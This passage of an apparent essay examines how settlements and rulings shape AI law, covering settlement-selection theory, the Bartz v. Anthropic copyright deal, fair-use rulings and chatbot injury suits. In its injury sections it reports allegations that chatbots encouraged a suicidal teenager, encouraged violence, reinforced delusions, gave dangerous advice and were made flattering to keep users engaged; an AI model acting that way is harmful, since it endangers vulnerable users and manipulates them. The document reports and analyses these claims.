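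Obvious cases tend to be settled or dropped, so close ones are more likely to reach a judgment. Suppose a chatbot developer's estimate of its own care is one standard deviation more favorable than the claimant's. If she thinks the developer was on the borderline, she puts her chance of winning at 50 percent, while the developer puts it at 16. This 34-point difference is larger than the 20-point difference that ruled out a settlement in the earlier example, so they go to trial. If she instead thinks the developer's care was two standard deviations above the minimum, she puts her chance at about 2 percent and the developer puts it near zero. They disagree about the facts as much as before but hardly at all about the result, so she will settle for a small sum or drop the claim.

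Priest and Klein therefore predicted that if both sides have the same amount at stake, claimants' share of wins at trial would approach 50 percent as the two sides' estimates become more accurate, whatever the legal standard. If the defendant has more at stake, claimants should win less than half. A defendant who is one of Galanter's repeat players would fit this second case.

According to Klerman and Lee, later research strongly supports the general claim that tried cases differ from settled ones. The best evidence comes from a study in which medical experts reviewed malpractice claim files. The doctors' side settled most of the claims that involved a medical error, and 10 percent of those claims went to trial, compared with 23 percent of claims without an error.

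Settled cases do not always differ from tried cases in the same way. In thirteenth-century England, people could bring private criminal prosecutions and settle them, until judges began to ignore the settlements and ask juries for verdicts. Klerman found that juries convicted 82 percent of the defendants who had not settled but only 37 percent of those who had, so weak accusations were more likely to settle. A study of injury suits in New York City found that people received almost the same amounts in settlements as they would have received on average at trial.

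The evidence for the 50 percent prediction is much weaker. Most studies find some other win rate, although one found rates close to 50 percent in types of cases that seldom went to trial. Another found that claimants won slightly less often when defendants had more at stake, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. Klerman and Lee add that a party with better information also tends to win more often at trial, because it settles the cases it knows are weak. A chatbot developer that has seen its own damaging test results would accept a settlement offer that a developer with good results would refuse. Trial outcomes would then make developers as a group look more careful than they are.

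### How few cases reach trial

Federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681, or 0.4 percent, reached a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In 1990, 9,263 cases reached a trial, or 4.3 percent of closed cases. The rate had fallen to 1.1 percent by 2015 and stayed between 0.5 and 0.7 percent from 2020 to 2024.

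The 2025 figure is unusually low partly because courts closed 162,125 cases in one category of personal injury suit and tried only 115 of them. Without that category, about 0.6 percent of cases reached trial. Of 7,835 copyright cases, which include many of the suits over AI training, only 21 (about 0.3 percent) reached trial and 3,314 ended without any court action, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. These figures leave out state courts, which hear many injury claims.

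Judges end many cases without a trial by ruling on a motion, so not every case that avoids trial settles. Priest and Klein mistakenly assumed that all such cases settle, and inferred a settlement rate of 99 percent from a trial rate of 1 percent. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. In other countries it is often 20 percent or lower.

Rulings on motions can produce more legal rules than trials do. Judge Chin ruled in 2013, without a trial, that Google's book scanning was fair use, and the ruling became a precedent on appeal. Juries, by contrast, often give no reasons for their verdicts. The number of trials has fallen since 1990, so the public hears far less evidence in open court, but judges are not necessarily making less law.

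### Precedent from a selected sample

Both Fiss and his critics have reason to worry about which disputes settle. If companies settle the claims they expect to lose, precedent will favor them more than it would if a fair sample of disputes had reached judgment. Lawyers use that precedent to value later claims, so an injured user who settles privately may get less because of other people's earlier settlements. If those settlements have skewed the law, it is harder to defend settlement as a bargain guided by law.

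Supporters of public rulings cannot simply treat the existing precedents as the public's answer, either. Suppose chatbot developers win the first ten appeals over bad medical advice. A legislator who reads only the opinions cannot tell whether the law favors developers or whether they settled the ten strongest claims against them. It would help to compare the court files of cases that settled with those of cases that ended in a ruling, as the malpractice researchers did, but that would miss any claims settled before anyone filed a complaint.

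The damage depends on why the cases that reach judgment are unusual. Close cases can produce good rules, because a judge has to explain where the line falls and hears strong arguments on both sides. Weak cases are more dangerous because a judge who dismisses a badly supported claim may state the rule more broadly than necessary, and the next claimant, with much better evidence, has to argue around it. Fewer settlements would reduce this problem only if the additional rulings came from stronger claims.

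More rulings might also reduce later disputes. According to Erichson, the legal scholar John Bronsteen argues that trials do this by stating the law. But a rule from an unrepresentative case may lead later claimants to settle for the wrong amount.

### Who wants a ruling, and who can pay for one

A claimant willing to refuse a generous settlement offer usually has interests beyond the case. State attorneys general, for example, act for future users as well as past ones, and several have sued OpenAI. A state can also pay for years of litigation. But it may prefer to change a company's conduct quickly rather than wait years for a precedent, as 51 attorneys general apparently did in their proposed settlement with Meta.

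A ruling that AI companies need permission to train on books would let large publishers charge more for every later license, but a defeat could make licenses worthless. Judging by the settlement model, they will therefore probably insist on a ruling mainly when they are confident of winning or when the companies offer too little. Individual authors, like those who settled with Anthropic over pirated books, have less to gain from the rule and need the money more.

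Advocacy groups may want a ruling more than money. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, note that one-shotters do better against powerful opponents when a government agency, a tenants' union or an environmental group supports them. Such a supporter is a repeat player and can pay for an appeal that an individual could not afford. It will also choose sympathetic clients and favorable courts, so its precedents come from a selected sample too. A client can still end the case by accepting the company's money, a risk the group avoids if it can sue in its own name. Plaintiffs' law firms face a similar conflict, since a ruling might help many future clients but the current client decides whether to settle.

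People with small claims and no outside support are the least likely to get a ruling. In a 1995 discrimination case, Posner, by then a federal appeals judge, wrote that an hourly worker could rarely expect an award large enough to cover the cost of developing the evidence, while the employer had good reason to spend heavily to discourage other suits. Posner said there was "no basis for confidence" that the employer had not discriminated, but the worker lost because he had not presented enough evidence, perhaps for lack of money.

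The woman whom a chatbot misled about her cold remedy would be in much the same position, since a week in hospital might justify only a modest award. If she had accepted terms of service with an arbitration clause, a private arbitrator might decide her claim instead of a court. Grossman and colleagues observe that repeat players often write such clauses into their standard contracts and choose the procedures. An arbitrator's decision, like a settlement, sets no precedent.

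## Whether the copyright settlements set a rule

A private settlement can set a norm without setting a precedent if other copyright owners and AI developers copy its terms. Galanter had heard that car accident lawyers copied settlements in this way. Such a norm could emerge from many disputes. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025) listed 65 American lawsuits in early December 2025, and its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) listed 138 at the end of August 2026. The obvious candidate for a norm is the price of about $3,000 a book in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

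### The rulings that came before the money

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in San Francisco. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites, mainly Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on these acts separately, without a trial. He held that training a language model on books was fair use, because the model learned from them to write something different, much as a person does. He held that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. He found that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and ordered a trial over the pirated copies.

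A month later he certified a class, which let the three authors sue on behalf of the owners of all the eligible books. American copyright law normally lets a jury award at least $750 for each work without proof of any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For the 482,460 works that the parties eventually listed, the minimum would have been about $362 million and the maximum about $72 billion. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification, but the two sides settled in August 2025, before the court answered.

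Anthropic settled after winning on training and losing on piracy, and the settlement left both rulings in place. After final approval, the company's deputy general counsel told reporters that the ruling on training "remains the law today" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That overstates the force of a trial judge's opinion, but Anthropic and its competitors can still cite the ruling, and the settlement removed the risk that the Ninth Circuit would reverse it in this case.

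### What the settlement covered

The settlement applied only to books on a fixed list. Each book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its US copyright also had to be registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of those books, including any past use in training. They kept their claims over anything Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025. Anthropic also had to destroy its pirated files.

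It remains unclear whether Anthropic used pirated copies to train Claude. AP (2026) reported that it had, but in the settlement the company stated that neither pirate dataset was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. A trial would have tested that statement in open court, and Luban worried about losing this kind of public test when cases settle.

Judge Alsup criticized the deal before giving it preliminary approval in September 2025. At the first hearing, earlier that month, he said he felt "misled" and that the agreement was "nowhere close to complete". He worried that lawyers would force it "down the throat of authors", according to Techdirt's *Anthropic's AI Lawsuit Settlement May Not Go Through*, which cites a Bloomberg Law report. He also wanted to know more about how owners would make their claims.

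Alsup then left the bench, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over. In an order of April 8, Martínez-Olguín (2026) told the class's lawyers to put further objections on the public docket. She heard objectors at a hearing in May but did not approve the settlement that day. *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (Currier, 2026) quotes a report about a class member whose single registration covered several books, which the list counted as one work. It also quotes another objection, that the deal set a "dangerous precedent" by letting a rich company buy its way out of piracy at a discount.

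Several objectors wanted remedies that money could not replace. They asked the judge to make Anthropic delete its models, name its sources in Claude's answers, or stop training on scanned books. One asked her to force the parties to go to trial, a step Fiss never proposed.

Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection on July 20, 2026. She wrote that requests such as deletion "go beyond the scope of this Settlement and the remedies attainable thereunder". A judge who reviews a class settlement can approve or reject it but cannot rewrite it, so her ruling leaves open whether a later court could order deletion after finding that a company broke the law. She gave more weight to the class's response. Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the listed works, and only 350 had validly opted out on time, which removed 1,802 works from the settlement.

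Her review changed the lawyers' pay more than the terms. The lawyers first asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million, and she awarded about $101.5 million, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). That left about $3,127 for each claimed work, according to a calculation in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). A publisher whose contract is still in force usually takes half, so many authors will receive about $1,560 a book. The British publisher Bloomsbury expected about $21 million from its 14,087 listed titles.

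Two law firms appealed over their exclusion from the fees, and one class member appealed over the terms. Despite the appeals, the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, were expected to go out in the week of November 23, according to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

### Whether $3,000 became a benchmark

Experts said in September 2025 that the sum would probably serve as an "anchor figure" for other AI companies that wanted to settle, according to Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025). It suited that role because it was public and simple, and a judge later found it fair. Techdirt noted that music publishers hoped to use it to win a similar deal. But six months later, their suit against Anthropic was still heading for a July hearing on whether a judge could decide it without a trial,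 according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

Copyright owners who rejected the settlement have cited its figure of $3,000 a title as too low. The journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors sued several AI companies in December 2025, and each wants up to $150,000 a title from each defendant, according to Writeo. In March 2026 the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul sued eight companies. Its complaint, quoted by Currier, describes $3,000 as "just 2%" of the legal maximum. According to Writer Beware, lawyers have since recruited authors with a letter that mentions $150,000 per work and per defendant, and says more than 1,000 authors and publishers have signed up. At $150,000 per defendant, one book could bring in $1.2 million from eight companies.

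These demands are poor evidence of what the claims are worth, since a law firm that charges nothing unless it wins has a strong incentive to advertise the maximum. But they show that copyright owners with other options don't treat $3,000 as the going rate. The number of lawsuits also more than doubled in the nine months after December 2025. An established price should make disputes easier to resolve, although it can also lead people to sue who had not thought of it before.

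Later settlements in the music industry provide even less information. The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024. By August 2026, one of the three had settled with Suno and two with Udio, according to the map from ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The companies announced licences for new music services when they settled but published no price per song, so outsiders can't tell whether their negotiators used the *Bartz* figure.

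The figure is also hard to apply to other disputes because it combines two estimates, the chance of winning and the likely award. Leaving legal costs aside, $3,000 could reflect a one-in-ten chance of winning $30,000 or a three-in-four chance of winning $4,000. Another company cannot tell from the figure which estimates the parties had in mind. Landes and Posner made the same point about settlements in general.

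Most of what can be inferred from the price came from public law. Congress set the $750 minimum, and both judges justified $3,000 by noting that it was four times as much. Alsup's ruling on piracy gave the authors a strong claim, and his certification of the class multiplied it by almost half a million. Without any one of these, the price would have been different. A developer that bought its books would owe nothing under Alsup's reasoning. Thirteen authors suing Meta also had evidence that the company knowingly used LibGen, but no class had been certified when a judge ruled on their claims in 2025. The $3,000 was therefore a price for pirating registered books on a large scale after a court had ruled against the defendant, not a price for training.

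### What the licences reveal

Licences are better evidence of the price of training on copyrighted work, because the owner and the developer agree on it before the copying starts. OpenAI has signed licences with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times* and News Corp, among others. The announcements usually name the publications and describe how ChatGPT will use them, but they omit the price.

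Most of the known figures come from journalists or from companies that must report to shareholders. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a 2024 agreement between its owner, News Corp, and OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. It also reported that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year under a 2025 deal. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, told investors in 2024 that Microsoft would pay an initial $10 million for access to its content. The film studio Lionsgate let the video company Runway train a model on its library that year but did not publish a price.

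Nobody can turn these totals into a price for one article or film. A news licence may cover the training of new models, the display of current stories in a chatbot's answers, and credits the publisher spends on the developer's products. The share paid for training is not public and may not exist as a separate item.

In November 2024, ten months before the *Bartz* settlement, HarperCollins asked some of its authors to license older non-fiction titles to an AI company for three years. The company would pay $5,000 a title, half of it to the author, and authors could refuse. The settlement cannot have influenced this earlier offer. The sums are of similar size, but HarperCollins was selling limited future use of selected books, while the *Bartz* class was releasing claims over past piracy. If later book licences clustered around the settlement's figure of $3,000 a title, that would be some evidence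 that the settlement had influenced them.

Licences also affect the arguments in court. One test of fair use is whether the copying harms the market for the original work, and publishers argue that unlicensed training costs them the fees that other developers pay. Alsup rejected this argument. Judge Vince Chhabria also rejected it in the Meta case as circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the law already requires permission. If higher courts accepted it, every private licence would strengthen the case for a public rule that developers must pay.

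### What the courts have decided

Chhabria ruled two days after Alsup, in the same federal court, and took nearly the opposite view of the law. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because a model could flood the market with competing works and reduce authors' sales. Meta still won, because the thirteen authors who sued had offered almost no evidence that this was happening. Their case continued on other issues. Contreras (2026), in *AI Copyright*, summarizes the holding as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering.

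The disagreement between the two trial judges leaves developers with little certainty, and other litigants are now arguing over it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that several outside briefs in *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft attack Chhabria's idea of a flooded market. That idea failed in San Francisco for lack of evidence and is now being argued again in New York.

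Only one American appeals court has ruled on AI training, in a case that began before ChatGPT existed. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a rival search tool on memos that a contractor had based on those headnotes. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were original enough for protection and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with their owner.

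The ruling's reach is disputed. Madigan's (2026) analysis for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, is titled *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to words when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The doctrine may apply to a headnote that closely follows a judge's own sentence.

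Ross's tool found existing court opinions and did not write new text, so a chatbot developer can argue that its own use is different. The developer will find it harder to get around the court's emphasis on direct competition when its chatbot answers questions that readers used to look to a newspaper to answer.

That issue is central to the *Times* case, which began in December 2023. On September 4, 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial. OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The figures do not conflict, because OpenAI counted copies in its models' output and the publishers counted articles that went into the models, and Stein must decide which kind of copying matters.

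The United States (2026) sided with OpenAI, telling Judge Stein that a misreading of fair use would hinder creative and scientific progress. In October the news organizations answered that the technology companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Stein must follow his appeals court's ruling on Google Books, which exists only because Judge Chin rejected the settlement in that case. In early November, almost three years after the suit began, the publishers were still waiting for a decision.

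Courts in Britain and Germany reached contrasting results within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The High Court then held that the finished model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only on a narrow trademark point.

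In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts. The court held that a model that has memorized a text contains a copy of it. The rulings differ partly because the facts differ, since lyrics that a chatbot can recite are stronger evidence of copying than photographs that a model cannot reproduce. But the courts also disagreed on whether numbers inside a model can count as a copy at all, and a developer that sells in both countries now knows about that disagreement.

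| Case | Ruling on copyright | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training was fair use; keeping a pirated library was not | Settled, with final approval in July 2026 | Only the parties |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Fair use, on the weak evidence before the judge | Continuing on other issues | Only Meta and the thirteen authors |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Not fair use for a competing search tool | Affirmed on appeal in September 2026 | Federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands |
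| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | None yet on fair use | Awaiting a decision in November 2026 | No one |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | The model was not an infringing copy | The High Court let Getty appeal on this point | Lower courts in England and Wales |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Memorized lyrics were copies | First ruling, open to appeal | Only the parties |

### What people outside the cases received

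Authors whose books were not on the *Bartz* list received no money, but Martínez-Olguín pointed out that they kept their right to sue. For many of them this right is worth little, because their books were left off the list for not being registered in time, and the same omission normally rules out the fixed awards of $750 or more. They would have to prove their actual losses, which for a single pirated copy might be the price of one book. Alsup's opinion helps them slightly more, since they can cite his view that a pirated library is not fair use, though his view that training is fair use counts against them.

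The price per work is alarming for a small developer because the total depends on the number of books, not the size of the company. A start-up that had downloaded the same files would face the same $1.5 billion. Techdirt reported fears that only the largest companies could afford such sums. Alsup's ruling is more useful to a start-up because it describes a cheaper way to proceed, which is to buy and scan the books. At $20 each, the 482,460 listed books would cost about $9.6 million, plus the cost of scanning. However, a judge who agreed with Chhabria might still find the training illegal. Obtaining a ruling is also expensive. Ross closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, more than five years before the appeals court explained what Ross had done wrong.

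The public can read the terms of the *Bartz* settlement, the objections to it and the judge's answers, but can learn far less about the music settlements or most licences. Some *Bartz* filings stayed sealed until January 21, 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline for opting out. Martínez-Olguín thought this did no harm, because Alsup's published rulings had given owners enough facts for an informed choice. Her answer suggests that the settlement relied heavily on those rulings. Litigation is not fully public either, and in the *Times* case redactions cover much of what each side considers its best evidence.

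Meta could provide the best test of whether $3,000 a book is a norm, since it faces claims over one of the same pirate libraries. If it and other companies paid about that much despite different legal risks, the parties would seem to be following the figure. Payments that varied with each company's risk would suggest that lawyers were pricing each case separately. Judges might also measure later class settlements against *Bartz*, which would give it some of the influence of a persuasive ruling. In the suits by authors who opted out, a series of $750 verdicts would make $3,000 look high and a few awards near $150,000 would make it look low, but a single unusual verdict should not displace an established norm.

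A norm should also change what companies do. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) says the settlement ends the "Wild West" era of training data, but offers no evidence of changed behavior. The training data summaries required by the EU's AI Act might eventually provide some. Even if they showed that developers had stopped using pirate libraries, the cause could be Alsup's ruling that such libraries are illegal. The ruling's effect would be hard to separate from the settlement's without knowing what the companies' lawyers had told them.

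## What the chatbot injury settlements leave undecided

Judge Alsup had ruled on most of the copyright questions in *Bartz* before the parties settled, but *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot injury, settled after one preliminary ruling. Defenders of such settlements can argue that the families receive compensation and the companies make their products safer, which may protect future users better than a legal opinion would. That argument is weaker if a company can undo the changes, or if nobody outside the case learned what went wrong.

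### What Megan Garcia alleged

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Judge Anne Conway summarized the allegations in her May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). At that stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so Garcia had not yet had to prove them.

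Shazeer and De Freitas, according to Garcia, developed a conversational model at Google, which refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left in 2021 and founded their own company. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, and Google rehired both founders.

Until that month the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Sewell started using it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, sometimes in sexual conversations. He became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and suspected social media. His parents took his phone away in February 2024, but he found it five days later. He told one of the characters he could come home to her right away, and the chatbot's reply encouraged him. He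 died soon afterwards.

### What the judge decided

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once done for its young male customers. But she thought the company had not explained why "words strung together" by a language model count as speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. She replied that courts protect games because they communicate ideas, so the question was how the chatbot's characters were similar to games.

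Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, which left the company free to make the argument again later.

The second dispute was whether Character.AI is a product. Under Florida law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, but courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. Conway allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design. Garcia had complained, for example, that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and programmed its characters to imitate human mannerisms. Conway cited a Florida trial court that had treated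 Lyft's app as a product in a case where an injured man claimed the app had distracted a driver.

This distinction is easier to apply to Lyft than to a chatbot. Age checks are clearly part of an app's design, but a language model's design also determines what it writes. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, a jury might reasonably call the reply either a design defect or an expression of an idea.

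Conway also considered whether the company owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida courts do not usually hold anyone responsible for failing to prevent another person's suicide unless they had custody of that person, and Garcia conceded that the company did not. But Conway held that a company that creates a foreseeable risk it can control must take precautions. She let Garcia pursue claims that Google supplied part of the product and knowingly assisted its maker. She rejected a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders.

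Garcia's lawyers called the decision "truly historic" in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). Free-speech advocates criticized it. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark", and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory. As FIRE explains, defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. No appeals court had reviewed the order by January 2026, when news organizations reported that Garcia and the defendants had agreed to settle. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas settled similar suits at the same time. The parties did not announce the terms, though Florida's law against concealing public hazards may limit what they can keep secret.

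### The questions that remain

Lawyers can still cite Conway's order, but other judges do not have to follow it. No appeals court had answered any of the questions below by early December 2026.

| Question | Conway's answer in May 2025 | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot's output protected speech? | Not on the arguments she had heard so far | In dispute again in a Florida shooting case |
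| Is a chatbot a product? | Yes, for claims about the app's design | Families make similar claims against OpenAI in California |
| Does its developer owe users a duty of care? | Yes, if the allegations were true | OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn of the Florida shooting |
| Is a company that supplied the technology liable? | Possibly, so the claims against Google could proceed | Open |
| Are founders or executives personally liable? | Too early to say | Florida and a California family are suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
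| Did the chatbot cause the death? | She had to assume that it did | A question of fact for each jury |

The Florida case concerns the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting has sued OpenAI, which wants a federal court to dismiss her suit. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the attack argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company. Conway's order helps these plaintiffs only a little, because Sewell was using the product himself and a shooting victim may never have used it. A judge could therefore accept Conway's reasoning on duty and still rule for OpenAI.

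Some later rulings have addressed other questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. He decided only that similar state court cases did not overlap enough with the federal suit to justify waiting. Courts have also refused to let chatbot companies use Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. That removes one possible defense, but a plaintiff must still show that the company did something wrong.

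Plaintiffs' early victories may not last. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that rulings like Conway's might give plaintiffs "false hope" about how such lawsuits will end. An appellate decision would have tested that, and the families might have lost.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they bring seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and request a jury trial. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations had become but did not end them. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the question at trial would be whether the company had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

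In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 such suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion for coordination, which discussed eight of the suits. Five of those involved deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. One judge can now handle the shared legal questions, which makes a useful ruling more likely than if every family litigated alone. But California's other courts would have to follow that ruling only if an appellate court adopted it.

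Four more people sued in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and their lawyers expect these cases to join the others. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

Also on October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The eight complaints have lawyers and long passages in common. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

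The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged violence and suicide, reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of making the chatbot flattering and humanlike to keep people using it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite whistleblowers' warnings and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as evidence that the company's reputation for safety was a façade. Iowa has a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

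The attorneys general are seeking civil penalties, damages, and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections for users. Some also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge might well doubt that a law against misleading consumers allows such an order. OpenAI could still agree to the restriction in a settlement, as the Cleveland firefighters' case shows, but that would leave the limits of the consumer law untested.

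The states could win without a court resolving the questions left open by *Garcia*, because a deception claim depends on what the company told people. A judge could rule that OpenAI misled parents in Iowa without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its developer owes users a duty of care. A company can also avoid the next deception claim by promising less.

OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate models. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also called for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a fair objection to making rules by settlement, because a deal between OpenAI and eight states would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

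### What the lawsuits have made public

People can learn from a lawsuit long before it ends. Garcia testified to the US Senate in September 2025, four months before news of her settlement. She attached her amended complaint and the company's motion to dismiss, so senators could read both sides' arguments (Garcia, 2025). Those documents remained in the public record after the settlement.

The Raines also alleged in their complaint that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This accusation was specific enough for legislators and reporters to follow up. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. The timing suggests the lawsuit, or the publicity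 around it, influenced the company, though OpenAI may have already planned the changes.

Complaints are weak evidence, however. Lawyers write them to win and can quote the most alarming lines from thousands of pages of conversation. Discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, produces better evidence, but only the parties usually see it. For instance, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers, but not the public, the chat logs of an ex-boyfriend she feared.

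The public is more likely to see such documents once they are part of the court file, because a party then needs a good reason to keep them sealed. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley applied this principle to lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An 18-year-old had killed eight people there in February, six of them children. The province, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she opened another account.

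OpenAI and Altman wanted to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret. Judge Corley refused a "blanket" seal and ordered the release of most of the logs on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Corley made an exception for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. The company also failed to show that a federal law on stored electronic communications covers ChatGPT.

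*Mother Jones* had already reported on some of these conversations, relying partly on unnamed sources. With the logs themselves, readers can check that reporting and engineers at other companies can study how the safeguards failed, even if every plaintiff later settles. The logs might have stayed secret if the parties had settled before Corley ruled. They can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police.

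### Social media as a comparison

Lawsuits over social media are several years ahead of those over chatbots and involve some of the same arguments about addictive design and children's safety. The comparison is imperfect because social media companies mostly distribute what other people post, while a chatbot generates its own replies.

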